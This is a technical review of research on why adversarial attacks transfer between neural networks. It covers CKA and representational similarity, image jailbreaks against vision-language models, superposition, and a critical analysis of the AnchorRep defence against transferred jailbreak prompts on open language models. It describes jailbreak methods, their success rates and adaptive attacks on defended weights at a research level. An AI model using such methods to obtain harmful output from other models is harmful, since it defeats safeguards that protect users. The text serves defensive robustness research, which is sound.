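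A rotation would produce this combination. It leaves CKA at 1 because the dot products between texts stay the same. The cosine between a text's two vectors behaves like $R$, which for a random rotation has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$. With 4,096 features, the standard deviation is less than 0.02, consistent with the measured values below 0.05. CKA is therefore a poor predictor of whether a vector from one model will work in another, since that depends on the rotation.

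The highest CKA scores may also result from a missing step in the calculation. Kornblith and colleagues subtract each feature's average before computing CKA, but the formula in Gupta and colleagues' appendix does not. Without this step, a large component that all texts share can hide everything else. Suppose one model represents four texts as (10, 1), (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, −1), and another represents them as (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The models group the texts in unrelated ways, and CKA is 0 with the averages removed, but the formula in the appendix gives 0.9999. If Gupta and colleagues computed their scores with the formula as printed, a score of 0.99 does not show that two models differ by little more than a rotation.

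The results for fine-tuned models are weaker evidence that alignment explains transfer than the cosines suggest. These models started from the same weights and changed little during at most 800 steps of further training, so they are similar in nearly every way, including how their later layers respond to a given vector. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that aligning the representations of different models restores transfer. Alignment may also matter for attacks through ordinary inputs, since *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* finds that text attacks transfer more often between models with similar representations.

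### Images in multimodal models

The two studies that prompted this work tested images built to make multimodal models produce harmful output. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models and found that such images worked reliably on the models used to build them but almost never on others. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found no transfer between models that convert images into discrete tokens.

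In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, attack images transferred no better when the models shared an image encoder or a language model, or when the image was built against eight models at once. They found partial transfer only between very similar models, such as successive checkpoints from one training run. They explicitly do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible.

Gupta and colleagues explain the failures by treating text as the true input of a multimodal model and images as perturbations of its activations. Most of these models have their own projector, the network that connects the image encoder to the language model, so the same altered image may become very different vectors in two language models.

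Several findings suggest that the projector affects whether attacks transfer. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Gupta and colleagues found that every pair of models they compared had projector outputs with low cosine similarity. By the last layer, representations were highly similar again in models that shared an underlying language model. Altered text did transfer between multimodal models, although success on individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues had also compared two models that started from identical weights, one of which had an extra training stage for the projector alone. Images built on the model without this stage did not transfer to the model with it.

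However, by the paper's own definition, altering an image is an attack on the input even when the models' projectors differ, because the attacker submits the same image file to every model. Image classifiers also process images through their own layers, yet altered images often transfer between them.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that image perturbations fail to transfer because they produce perpendicular vectors in different models. The two-network example shows that perpendicular vectors are not enough to make an attack fail. If an altered image changes the first network's features by $(-1, -2)$, it changes the second network's features by $Q^{-1}(-1, -2) = (-2, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the first change. Yet the image lowers both networks' scores by 5, because the second network's weights are rotated along with its features. For an image attack to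 fail, the victim's later layers must also respond differently to the change the image causes in the victim's features.

Gupta and colleagues also added perturbations after the projector and optimised them only with respect to the language model. These perturbations transferred to other models, even though the models' representations of ordinary images were dissimilar at that point. In the linear model, the effect of a vector $v$ on the second network is $\tilde w \cdot v$, which depends on how the later layers use the vector and not on the features already there. Two language models derived from the same original could therefore respond similarly to $v$ even if their projectors represent images differently, and cosine similarity between image features would not detect that similar response.

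Image attacks that do transfer are more direct evidence against the general claim. The embedding-matching attacks by Li and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues change only pixels, yet they fool commercial models whose encoders and projectors the attackers have never seen. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues report that a single perturbation, added to many different images, fools a range of CLIP encoders and the multimodal models built on them.

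In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues note that successful image attacks, unlike those of Schaeffer and colleagues, tend to change the image's meaning, provoke generally toxic output, or aim at one specific result instead of making a model follow any harmful request. They leave open which of these differences matters. Huang and colleagues built a perturbation that works across images and tasks, so an attack doesn't have to be specific to one image to transfer.

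The attacker's objective may explain much of the conflict. An embedding-matching attack tries to make an encoder represent, for example, a picture of a dog as a boat. If the victim's encoder also represents the altered picture as a boat, its own projector will pass this on to the language model, just as it would for a photograph of a boat, so the surrogate's and victim's projectors need not be similar. An attack optimised for a particular response can instead exploit any vector that happens to affect one projector and one language model, even if the vector corresponds to nothing a person could see in the picture. The comparison with activation perturbations is more plausible for these response-optimised attacks.

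Even then, the failures may simply occur because the optimiser finds solutions peculiar to the models it uses. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that their images had 786,432 colour values with 256 possible levels each, which gives an attacker far more freedom than a short text does. As evidence for this explanation, they note that building an image against eight models took no longer than building one against a single model. But in the linear model, one vector can also affect eight networks at once, so this observation is consistent with both explanations.

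Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that a single image built on one model can elicit harmful output from others, and they attribute the earlier failures to overfitting. Both points give stronger support to the simpler explanation. The target models include some from separate families, with projectors trained independently of the surrogate's, so different projectors may make transfer harder but do not prevent it.

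The results of Rando and colleagues are also difficult to attribute to projectors, because the models they tested have no separate projector and turn images into discrete tokens, much as they do with text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes the transfer of text attacks to a shared, discrete tokenizer, but discrete image tokens evidently did not make image attacks transfer between these models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models' internal representations of images may also be too dissimilar, though they did not measure those representations.

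## Whether similar representations predict transfer

Rotating a hidden layer can stop an activation perturbation from transferring, as Gupta and colleagues argue, but an attack on the input still works if the later weights rotate with the layer. A score that ignores rotation, such as CKA, might therefore predict the transfer of input attacks better than cosine similarity does. If it did, a developer could compare a new network with existing ones and estimate how many attacks would transfer. Researchers have found a relation between similarity and transfer in tiny networks, where they can work out the best attack exactly, but not when they looked in large image classifiers.

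### More concepts than dimensions

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) explains transfer through superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The paper calls these concepts "features", and each is a direction in the layer's activation space rather than a single activation. ResNet-18, for example, uses the 512 numbers in its last hidden layer to tell apart 1,000 ImageNet classes. At most 512 directions in that layer can be at right angles to one another, so some class directions must overlap. Moving the hidden vector along one of these overlapping directions also changes the scores of other classes.

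Stevinson and colleagues studied this in small linear networks. The input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, mostly zeros, with one block of numbers for each of $k$ classes. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input $x$ into $m$ hidden values, with $m$ smaller than $k$, and then computes the class scores $z$:

$$h = W_e\,x, \qquad z = W_d\,h$$

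The networks learned the task with more than 95% accuracy. Because the rule is simple, the researchers could recompute the correct class after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct class.

Let $v_i$ be the direction in which input value $i$ moves the hidden vector, and $w_c$ the direction along which the network reads the score for class $c$. An attacker with a limit on Euclidean length wants to raise class $t$ relative to class $s$. The best choice is to change each input value in proportion to

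$$\delta_i \propto v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

If no class directions overlapped, the attacker would change only the inputs for $s$ and $t$. When directions overlap, changing the inputs for other classes also helps. PGD, which does not use the formula, found almost the same perturbations, with an average cosine similarity to the formula's of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

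Rotating all the directions together doesn't change any dot product in the formula, so it doesn't change the best attack. The next table shows this for three networks, each with three classes, two hidden dimensions and one input value per class, where $v_c = w_c$. The first and third networks come from the paper, and the second is the first rotated by 90 degrees.

| Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Best attack from class 1 to class 2 |
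|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| First, rotated | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Third | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (−1, 1, −1.41) |

The third network differs from the first only in the direction for class 3, yet its best attack also lowers the input for that class. This attack raises class 2's score relative to class 1's by 4 in the third network but only 2 in the first.

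### Changing the geometry through the data

Stevinson and colleagues varied the training data to change how similarly networks arrange their classes. In one version, all inputs were independent. In another, inputs came in pairs from two classes that were always active together. In the last, the classes formed a ring, and neighbouring classes tended to be active at the same time. Training tends to keep the directions of classes that are active together from interfering, so stronger correlations leave fewer possible arrangements.

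For each version, they trained ten networks from different random starts, giving 45 pairs. They scored each pair's similarity by listing the cosines between all class directions in each network and correlating the two lists. Like CKA, this score is unaffected by rotation.

| Training data | Geometric similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Geometric similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate (%) |
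|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5 |
| Paired classes | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33 |
| Ring of classes | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98 |

The trend is clear, but it is based on three averages, and the data changed along with the geometry. A stricter test would be to compare pairs within one row, or to set the class directions by hand while keeping the data the same.

In these networks, similar geometry also implies nearly the same function. Input $i$ contributes to the score of class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot v_i$, and after training the input directions $v_i$ nearly coincide with the class directions $w_c$. The dot products between class directions therefore describe almost everything the network does. Two networks with similar dot products will give similar scores to every input, altered or not, so attacks must transfer between them. This argument does not extend to deep networks,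 because the arrangement of classes in the last layer does not determine how the earlier layers map pixels to it.

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same geometry in vision transformers that had a narrow layer before the class scores and were trained on small photographs. On CIFAR-10, the cosines between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across random starts. Attacks also had the predicted side effects. For example, a perturbation that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Across attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two hidden dimensions and 0.16 with ten. These experiments examined the form of the attacks, and the researchers measured transfer only in the small linear networks.

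One of their side results suggests a way to test transfer in real classifiers. When they started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other photographs, the ten CIFAR-10 classes were arranged differently each time. Such networks share most of their early processing but not their class geometry. If attacks still transferred between them, similar class geometry would not be the main cause of transfer.

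### Twenty image classifiers

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional networks from torchvision, ranging from AlexNet to large RegNets. For each pair of networks, they computed CKA between the layers and summarised the results in one score. The scores ranged from 0.32, for VGG11 and DenseNet-201, to 0.57, for the small networks SqueezeNet and MNASNet.

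That range is narrow, probably because the score mixes layers from all depths. It even compares the first layer of one network with the last layer of the other, so a network compared with itself would score below 1. Klause and Bunzel therefore also tried a version that compares only layers at similar relative depths. Its scores ranged more widely, from 0.40 to 0.75, and were higher within families such as VGG and ResNet, but the conclusions did not change.

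They then ran 14 attacks, using each network in turn as the surrogate, and correlated its similarity to the other 19 networks with the transfer rates. Four correlation coefficients gave similar results. No attack showed a consistent correlation across surrogates. The correlation was consistent for some surrogates, including AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets, but the ResNets and RegNets showed none. Some of the highest correlations were for FGSM and PGD with AlexNet as the surrogate, but in those cases the transfer rates differed by only 7 points across victims.

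Network size alone could produce correlations like AlexNet's. Similarity fell as the difference in the number of layers grew, and the reported transfer rates were higher for larger victims. For attacks made on a small surrogate, larger victims would therefore be less similar and have higher transfer rates, whether or not similarity affected transfer. Klause and Bunzel used only the absolute value of each correlation, so their summary does not distinguish this negative correlation from a positive one, in which more similar networks share more attacks.

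### What the success rates measure

Klause and Bunzel do not define "success" or give the perturbation budget, and their rates look strange beside those of other studies. These are averages over all pairs of networks:

| Reported success of transferred attacks (%) | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46 | 75 |
| FGSM | 64 | 83 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 93 | 93 |
| DeepFool | 92 | – |
| Boundary Attack | – | 94 |

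Targeted attacks normally transfer much worse than untargeted ones, but here they transfer as well or better. The last three attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so they usually transfer poorly, because a victim whose boundary is slightly further away will still classify the input correctly. The most accurate victims also had the highest rates. The largest RegNet had the highest rate for all 14 attacks, while SqueezeNet and AlexNet had the lowest averages.

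All of this would make sense if the figures were the victims' accuracy on the attacked images. Untargeted PGD would then be the most effective attack, leaving 46% of answers correct, and the Boundary Attack the least effective. But attacks on the surrogate itself averaged 87%, which is far too high for accuracy under a white-box attack, although the two sets of figures may measure different things. An accuracy of 94% would also require an easy set of images, since AlexNet misclassifies many ordinary ImageNet photographs.

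The uncertainty affects the paper's conclusion that larger networks are more vulnerable to transferred attacks. If the figures are accuracies, larger networks are less vulnerable. Klause and Bunzel's failure to find a consistent relation holds under either reading, because they used only the size of each correlation, and replacing each rate by 100 minus that rate changes only the sign.

### Predicting transfer with a decision tree

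They had more success with a decision tree, which predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs. The inputs were the similarity score and the number of layers in each of the two networks. They trained the tree on a random 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one percentage point of the true rate. They also measured how much the tree's squared error improved on that of always guessing the average, so a negative improvement means the tree did worse.

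| Attacks | Accurate, untargeted (%) | Accurate, targeted (%) | Improvement, untargeted (%) | Improvement, targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 74 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71 | 91 | 94 | 98 |
| White-box | 4 | 3 | −34 | −15 |
| All | 4 | 8 | −25 | −2 |

The good results probably have little to do with similarity. Twenty networks form 380 ordered pairs, so with a random split each victim appears in about 15 of the training pairs for an attack. The number of layers largely identifies the victim. For black-box and Carlini-Wagner attacks, changing the surrogate changed the transfer rate by at most 10 points, so the tree could learn each victim's usual rate and repeat it. Klause and Bunzel looked for a pattern linking transfer rates to similarity and found none. For example, SqueezeNet is most similar to MNASNet, but the transfer rate for that pair is among the lowest.

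A developer with a new network has no earlier transfer rates for it. Researchers could imitate that situation by leaving out every pair that includes a given network, training the tree on the other pairs, and predicting the missing rates. Training a second tree without the similarity score would show whether the score improves the predictions. Until someone runs these tests, the 96% is not evidence that similarity can predict transfer to an unseen network.

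CKA is still used for this purpose, for example in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), to compare convolutional networks. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that superposition can distort standard similarity scores. A weak correlation between CKA and transfer might therefore mean that CKA measures similarity poorly, not that similarity and transfer are unrelated.

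### Measuring similarity by transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned the problem round and used transfer to measure how similar two networks are. Take $N$ images that networks $A$ and $B$ both classify correctly, and attack each image once on $A$, giving $x_i^A$, and once on $B$, giving $x_i^B$. Their score, SAT, is the logarithm of the average success rate in the two directions:

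$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log\left[\frac{100}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{1}[A(x_i^B)\neq y_i] + \mathbb{1}[B(x_i^A)\neq y_i]\right)\right]$$

A small minimum value keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. The highest possible score is $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

Hwang and colleagues applied it to 69 ImageNet classifiers, using PGD with 50 steps and a budget of 8 out of 255. They chose only models with an accuracy between 79% and 83%, which removes a factor that could have influenced Klause and Bunzel's rates. They also trained ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer several times with different settings. Undoing the logarithm turns their average scores into typical transfer rates:

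| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50: SAT | Typical rate (%) | Vision transformer: SAT | Typical rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 | 69 | 4.21 | 67 |
| Settings such as learning rate | 4.05 | 57 | 4.22 | 68 |
| Training method, such as data augmentation | 3.27 | 26 | 3.44 | 31 |

Across the 69 architectures, the average score was 2.73, a typical rate of about 15%. Architecture therefore makes far more difference than the random start, with the training method in between. The type of network (convolutional, transformer or neither) mattered most, followed by features such as the design of the first layer and the input image size.

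The effect of input size may be partly an artefact of resizing. When two models took images of different sizes, Hwang and colleagues resized the attacked image to fit the victim model. Resizing can weaken an attack, so these models could look less similar than they are.

Combining two models tended to reduce errors more when their SAT was lower, meaning that fewer attacks transferred between them (correlation −0.32 over all 2,346 pairs). But SAT cannot show that similarity explains transfer, because it is calculated from transfer rates. Testing that explanation requires a separate similarity measure, such as CKA on the same 69 models, and a check of whether it agrees with SAT.

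### Transfer in one direction only

SAT averages the transfer rates in both directions between two networks, so rates of 80% and 10% produce the same SAT as 45% both ways. This hides the fact that transfer often works much better one way than the other, as it did between the wide and narrow networks of Szegedy and colleagues.

Some researchers cite the asymmetry of transfer as an objection to explaining it by similarity, since $A$ is exactly as similar to $B$ as $B$ is to $A$. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, reply that an altered image transfers if the victim has a decision boundary between it and the original. Overall similarity makes this more likely, but the outcome still depends on the image. The reply is correct, but it nearly restates the definition of transfer and doesn't explain why the boundaries lie where they do.

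Transfer between similar networks can be asymmetric. Suppose that, in a given direction from an image, one network's decision boundary is 1.0 away and another's is 1.5 away. With a budget of 1.2, an attack in that direction fools the first network but not the second, whichever network the attacker used as the surrogate. The gap between the boundaries is 0.5 in both cases, but the first network is easier to fool because its boundary is closer to the image.

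This suggests separating three influences on the transfer rate $T_{sv}$ from surrogate $s$ to victim $v$:

$$T_{sv} = a_s + b_v + c\cdot\mathrm{sim}(s,v) + \text{error}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of attacks built on $s$, $b_v$ is how easily $v$ can be fooled, and $c$ is the effect of similarity. The similarity term cancels in the difference $T_{sv} - T_{vs}$, so under this model a symmetric similarity score cannot explain the asymmetry. It may still help explain the average of the two directions if the analysis also accounts for $a$ and $b$.

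The victim's own properties can affect transfer considerably. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted CLIP models to favour simpler or more complex functions. After further training, the models that favoured simpler functions were more robust to transferred attacks but less robust to direct ones. Robustness to direct attacks is therefore not always a good estimate of $b_v$.

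Another answer is to use a directional similarity measure. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network with the same output for every image would be unaffected by any change that leaves another network unaffected, but the reverse would not hold. CKA gives the same score in both directions, and it is computed only on a given set of images, without testing how either network responds to changes in them. In one of their comparisons, an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one had a CKA of 0.536. When they again matched noise images to photographs, the two networks gave the same label to 55.5% of the images matched in the robust network, but only 14.0% of those matched in the ordinary one.

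Transfer also varies between images. Katzir and Elovici trained 101 networks, identical except for their random starting weights, to classify handwritten digits. Using one network as the surrogate, they made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images and measured the share of the other networks that each version fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.18 across all the images, but averaged only 0.02 among untargeted attacks on the same original image. Success depended much more on the original image than on the perturbation, and a score for a pair of networks cannot capture this variation between images.

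Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot predict whether a given image will fool a given victim model. Their images were an especially hard case, because the method they used stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. A stronger perturbation would be more likely to fool a victim whose boundary differs slightly from the surrogate's.

### Nearby boundaries and a counterexample

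*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distance between models' decision boundaries. The researchers started from a test image, moved in a straight line, and recorded the distance at which each model changed its answer. The difference between two models' distances is the gap between their boundaries in that direction. They tested a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, all trained on handwritten digits, and moved toward an adversarial image, toward a real image of another class, and in random directions.

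For most pairs of models, the gap between their decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the nearer boundary. In one test with two neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. Adversarially training the victim widened the gap to 0.63. The attack moved the image by 5, more than enough to cross both boundaries.

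Tramèr and colleagues show that two accurate models do not necessarily share attacks, even if both are vulnerable. They trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixel values, to distinguish the digits 3 and 7. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them.

The researchers then changed two pixels at the centre of every image. In images of a 3, one pixel was positive and the other negative. In images of a 7, both had the same sign:

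| Digit | Possible signs of the two pixels | Sign of their product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (+, −) or (−, +) | − |
| 7 | (+, +) or (−, −) | + |

Each pixel can be positive or negative for either digit, so neither pixel alone helps the linear model, which continues to use the digit's shape. The quadratic model can use the product of the two pixels, which identifies the digit perfectly. Both models remained easy to fool, the linear model by ordinary gradient attacks and the quadratic model by changing signs at the centre. Neither attack transferred, and fooling both models required combining the two attacks.

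The example is artificial, but it shows that an attack can fail to transfer between two models even when both are accurate and vulnerable. The models must also rely on some of the same signals. In this limited sense, the example supports the view that shared representations explain transfer.

Yet a shared signal may come directly from the data. For the original task, Tramèr and colleagues built an attack without a surrogate model by moving each image along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. A shift of length 4 reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for the linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They prove that such an attack fools a model on at least some inputs if the model's features preserve this direction well enough and its final weights point along the difference between the class averages. Two models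 can therefore be vulnerable to the same attack because both preserve a simple difference between the classes, even if the rest of their representations have little in common.

### Whether robust networks converge

Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that adversarial training leads networks to nearly the same representation, regardless of architecture or starting weights. Their evidence came from ImageNet and relied heavily on one similarity measure, CKA. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich repeated the test with CKA and three other measures on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10.

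On the full ImageNet, all four measures showed representations becoming more similar as robustness increased. On the other two datasets, only the measure that compares each image's nearest neighbours showed a significant trend for ordinary images. The convergence on ImageNet is therefore not specific to CKA, but it is not a general result of adversarial training.

Even on ImageNet, more robust networks agreed less often on the labels of ordinary photographs. By three of the four measures, representations were also more similar for images on which two networks disagreed than for images on which they agreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns features into class scores. When they retrained only that layer, the networks' answers became more alike. Two networks can therefore have similar features but different decision boundaries, and transfer depends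 on those boundaries.

Another test used images that one network represents almost the same way as a chosen photograph. Other networks' representations and predictions on these images became more similar as robustness increased, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. This fits the finding by Springer and colleagues that slightly robust surrogates make copied features transfer better. But training for robustness also makes a victim network harder to fool. Two very robust networks could have identical representations and still share no successful attack within a small perturbation budget, because no attack that small would fool either of them.

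### From correlation to cause

To test whether similarity causes transfer, researchers would have to change similarity while keeping accuracy and robustness to direct attacks the same. Stevinson and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues changed the training data, which affects similarity but also much else about what the networks learn. Wiedeman and Wang came closer by weakening the correlation between the features of classifiers trained on the same data. *AnchorRep* (2026) likewise pushes the representations of language models apart as a defence. Such an experiment is evidence of cause only if attacks built directly on the altered model still fool it about as easily as before. Otherwise, transfer may have fallen because the model became harder to fool with any attack.

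## Training representations apart as a defence

If similar representations cause transfer, a developer should be able to reduce transfer by making a model's representations less like those of other models. *AnchorRep*, from September 2026, reports an attempt at this with five open language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The attacks are text prompts designed to obtain harmful answers.

### The loss and the data

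The defence compares the model with a second one, the anchor, whose weights stay fixed. Both models read the same prompts, and the researchers record the hidden vector at each prompt's last token, halfway through the layers. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathrm{CKA}(X_d, X_a) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherency}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

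where $X_d$ and $X_a$ are the tables of hidden vectors for the defended model and the anchor. The first term pushes the two models apart. On its own, at the strength needed for full protection, it also damaged the model's answers to harmless questions. Two of the other terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{harmful}}\cos(h_i, r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{coherency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} w_i\left\|h_i - h_i^{\text{base}}\right\|^2$$

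Here $h_i$ is the hidden vector for prompt $i$, $h_i^{\text{base}}$ is its value before training, and $N_h$ is the number of harmful prompts. The direction $r$ points from the average hidden vector for harmful prompts alone to the average for the same prompts followed by a refusal. The refusal term therefore moves harmful prompts toward the state in which the model refuses. The coherency term keeps each $h_i$ near $h_i^{\text{base}}$, with a weight $w_i$ of 5 for harmless prompts and 1 for harmful ones. The KL term keeps the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts close to their original values. The last term trains the model on written refusals.

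The training data consist of 30 harmful prompts, 500 ordinary passages from Wikipedia and 200 harmless questions on sensitive topics. They include no attack prompts. The CKA term uses only the harmful prompts for four of the models, but for Mistral-7B it also uses the ordinary passages. Mistral's weights are $\gamma = 0.7$, $\alpha = 0.15$, $\beta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.04$. Training takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics card, and the developer can merge the adapter into the model, so the defence does not slow the model down.

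### Transfer, ability and refusals

The researchers tried 2,020 attack prompts on each model before and after training. The prompts came from 20 surrogate models, one of which was usually the undefended version of the victim. The success rates below exclude answers that sounded compliant but contained nothing usable, which the researchers identified by hand. The refusal rates are for OR-Bench Hard, a set of harmless questions that models tend to refuse.

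| Defended model | Anchor | Attack success before (%) | After (%) | Refusals before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Qwen-1.5-7B | 36.02 | 1.14 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | Qwen-1.5-7B | 2.87 | 0.00 | 28.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Phi-3 | 1.49 | 0.43 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | Llama-3-8B | 1.34 | 0.00 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | Llama-3-8B | 1.14 | 0.95 | 50.1 | 56.3 |

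Only Mistral was very vulnerable to begin with, so most of the evidence comes from one model. Its protection extended to surrogates that played no part in training. For the 18 surrogates other than Mistral and its anchor, attack success fell from 34% to 1%. On prompts from HarmBench, a separate collection, success on Mistral fell from 11.8% to 2.0%, but on Qwen-1.5-14B it rose slightly, from 5.4% to 6.4%.

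The training reduced the models' abilities only slightly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.5 points, and conversation scores on MT-Bench, which go up to 10, changed by between −0.09 and +0.40. The effect on refusals is less certain. On a second set of harmless questions, Vicuna's refusals rose by 12.8 points, while Mistral's fell by 8. Repeating the Llama-3 training with the same settings gave a refusal rate of 38.5% on OR-Bench instead of 58.3%, so differences of a few points may be noise.

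### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who has the defended weights can optimise new prompts against them. The researchers tested five such methods on each model, and the defence lowered success in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and method and raised it in none. On defended Mistral, the five methods succeeded between 2% and 66% of the time, compared with 58% to 82% before the defence. But the method that perturbs the model's input embeddings directly still succeeded 86% of the time on defended Qwen-1.5-14B and 88% on defended Vicuna.

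*AnchorRep* also reports, in its main results, a 2% success rate on Mistral for attacks "optimized on the defended model". The same kind of attack succeeded 40% of the time in the direct tests, so the 2% almost certainly refers to prompts built on Mistral before the defence. The 40% figure is more appropriate for assessing a deployed model whose weights are public.

Nobody has yet run an attack that targets the defended model and its anchor together. Training Llama-3 against two anchors instead of one might make such an attack harder. Transfer to these versions stayed at 0.6% or less, but the tests used only the old prompts.

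### What a lower CKA means

Rotating the representations does not change CKA, so the CKA term does not reward the adapter for learning a rotation. The adapter has to change which prompts lie close together and which lie far apart. This matters more for attacks on the input, which can survive a rotation.

However, a model can have a low CKA with the anchor and still contain everything the anchor does. Suppose the anchor represents four prompts by a single feature, and the defended model keeps that feature and adds a larger one:

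| Prompt | Anchor | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 3) |
| B | 1 | (1, −3) |
| C | −1 | (−1, 3) |
| D | −1 | (−1, −3) |

CKA falls from 1 to $16/(4\sqrt{4^2 + 36^2})$, or about 0.11. If the later layers don't use the second feature, the model's outputs on all four prompts are unchanged, and any attack that works through the first feature still succeeds.

Qian and Pehlevan's *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes how a network trained to differ from a reference network can exploit this loophole. It can keep the old solution in some dimensions and fill the others with irrelevant activity, which can bring CKA arbitrarily close to 0. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating existing features can have the same effect without any irrelevant activity. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues reports that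 moving a single data point can reduce the CKA of two identical representations almost to 0 without making the classes harder to separate. The coherency term in AnchorRep discourages large additions, but it is weakest on the harmful prompts.

Qian and Pehlevan avoid the problem by penalising how well a linear map from the new network's activity predicts the reference network's. In the example above, a linear map from the defended model's activity predicts the anchor's perfectly, so this penalty would detect the hidden copy. AnchorRep's 30 prompts would be too few to compute it, because a linear map from a hidden vector with 4,096 entries can usually fit any 30 targets exactly. The penalty would need thousands of prompts, or the map would have to be scored on prompts not used to fit it.

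Linear CKA is also uninformative when it is calculated from only two prompts. Subtracting the average always leaves the two points opposite each other, so the score for two distinct prompts is 1, whatever the models. *AnchorRep* gives conflicting figures for the number of prompts in each CKA calculation, from one or two harmful prompts per step up to 16. In any step with only two, the CKA term would give the adapter no training signal. But the measured CKA fell as $\gamma$ increased, so the term must have had some effect.

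### Did lower similarity stop the attacks?

Two of the five terms teach the model to refuse, which could reduce transfer without any help from CKA. The researchers varied $\gamma$ on Mistral while keeping the other weights fixed:

| Weight on CKA ($\gamma$) | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, ordinary text | Transfer (%) | Change in refusals (points) | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.0 | +32.4 | −0.29 |
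| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.0 | +76.4 | −1.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 1.1 | +4.1 | −0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.5 | +49.0 | −2.34 |

Transfer was already zero without the CKA term. The term's benefit, at the right strength, was that the model still answered harmless questions. The researchers describe the term as restraining the refusal training, but they also call it the core security mechanism, a claim this table does not support.

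Other runs show more directly that lower CKA does not always mean less transfer. On Qwen-1.5-7B, one version of the training brought the CKA for harmful prompts to 0.13, and attacks from other models succeeded 2% of the time. A second version brought it to 0.12, but the attacks succeeded 16% of the time. A third version, which applied the CKA term only to ordinary text, left the CKA for harmful prompts at 0.42 and still had a transfer rate of 2%. On Llama-3, applying the CKA term one layer earlier than usual gave a transfer rate of 13%, compared with 1% for the undefended model.

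The researchers also retrained four earlier defences that use no anchor on Mistral. Three of them cut transfer to between 1.0% and 1.9%, about the same as AnchorRep, but turned 10% to 34% of the answers to harmless questions into gibberish. AnchorRep produced no gibberish, which is its advantage over these three.

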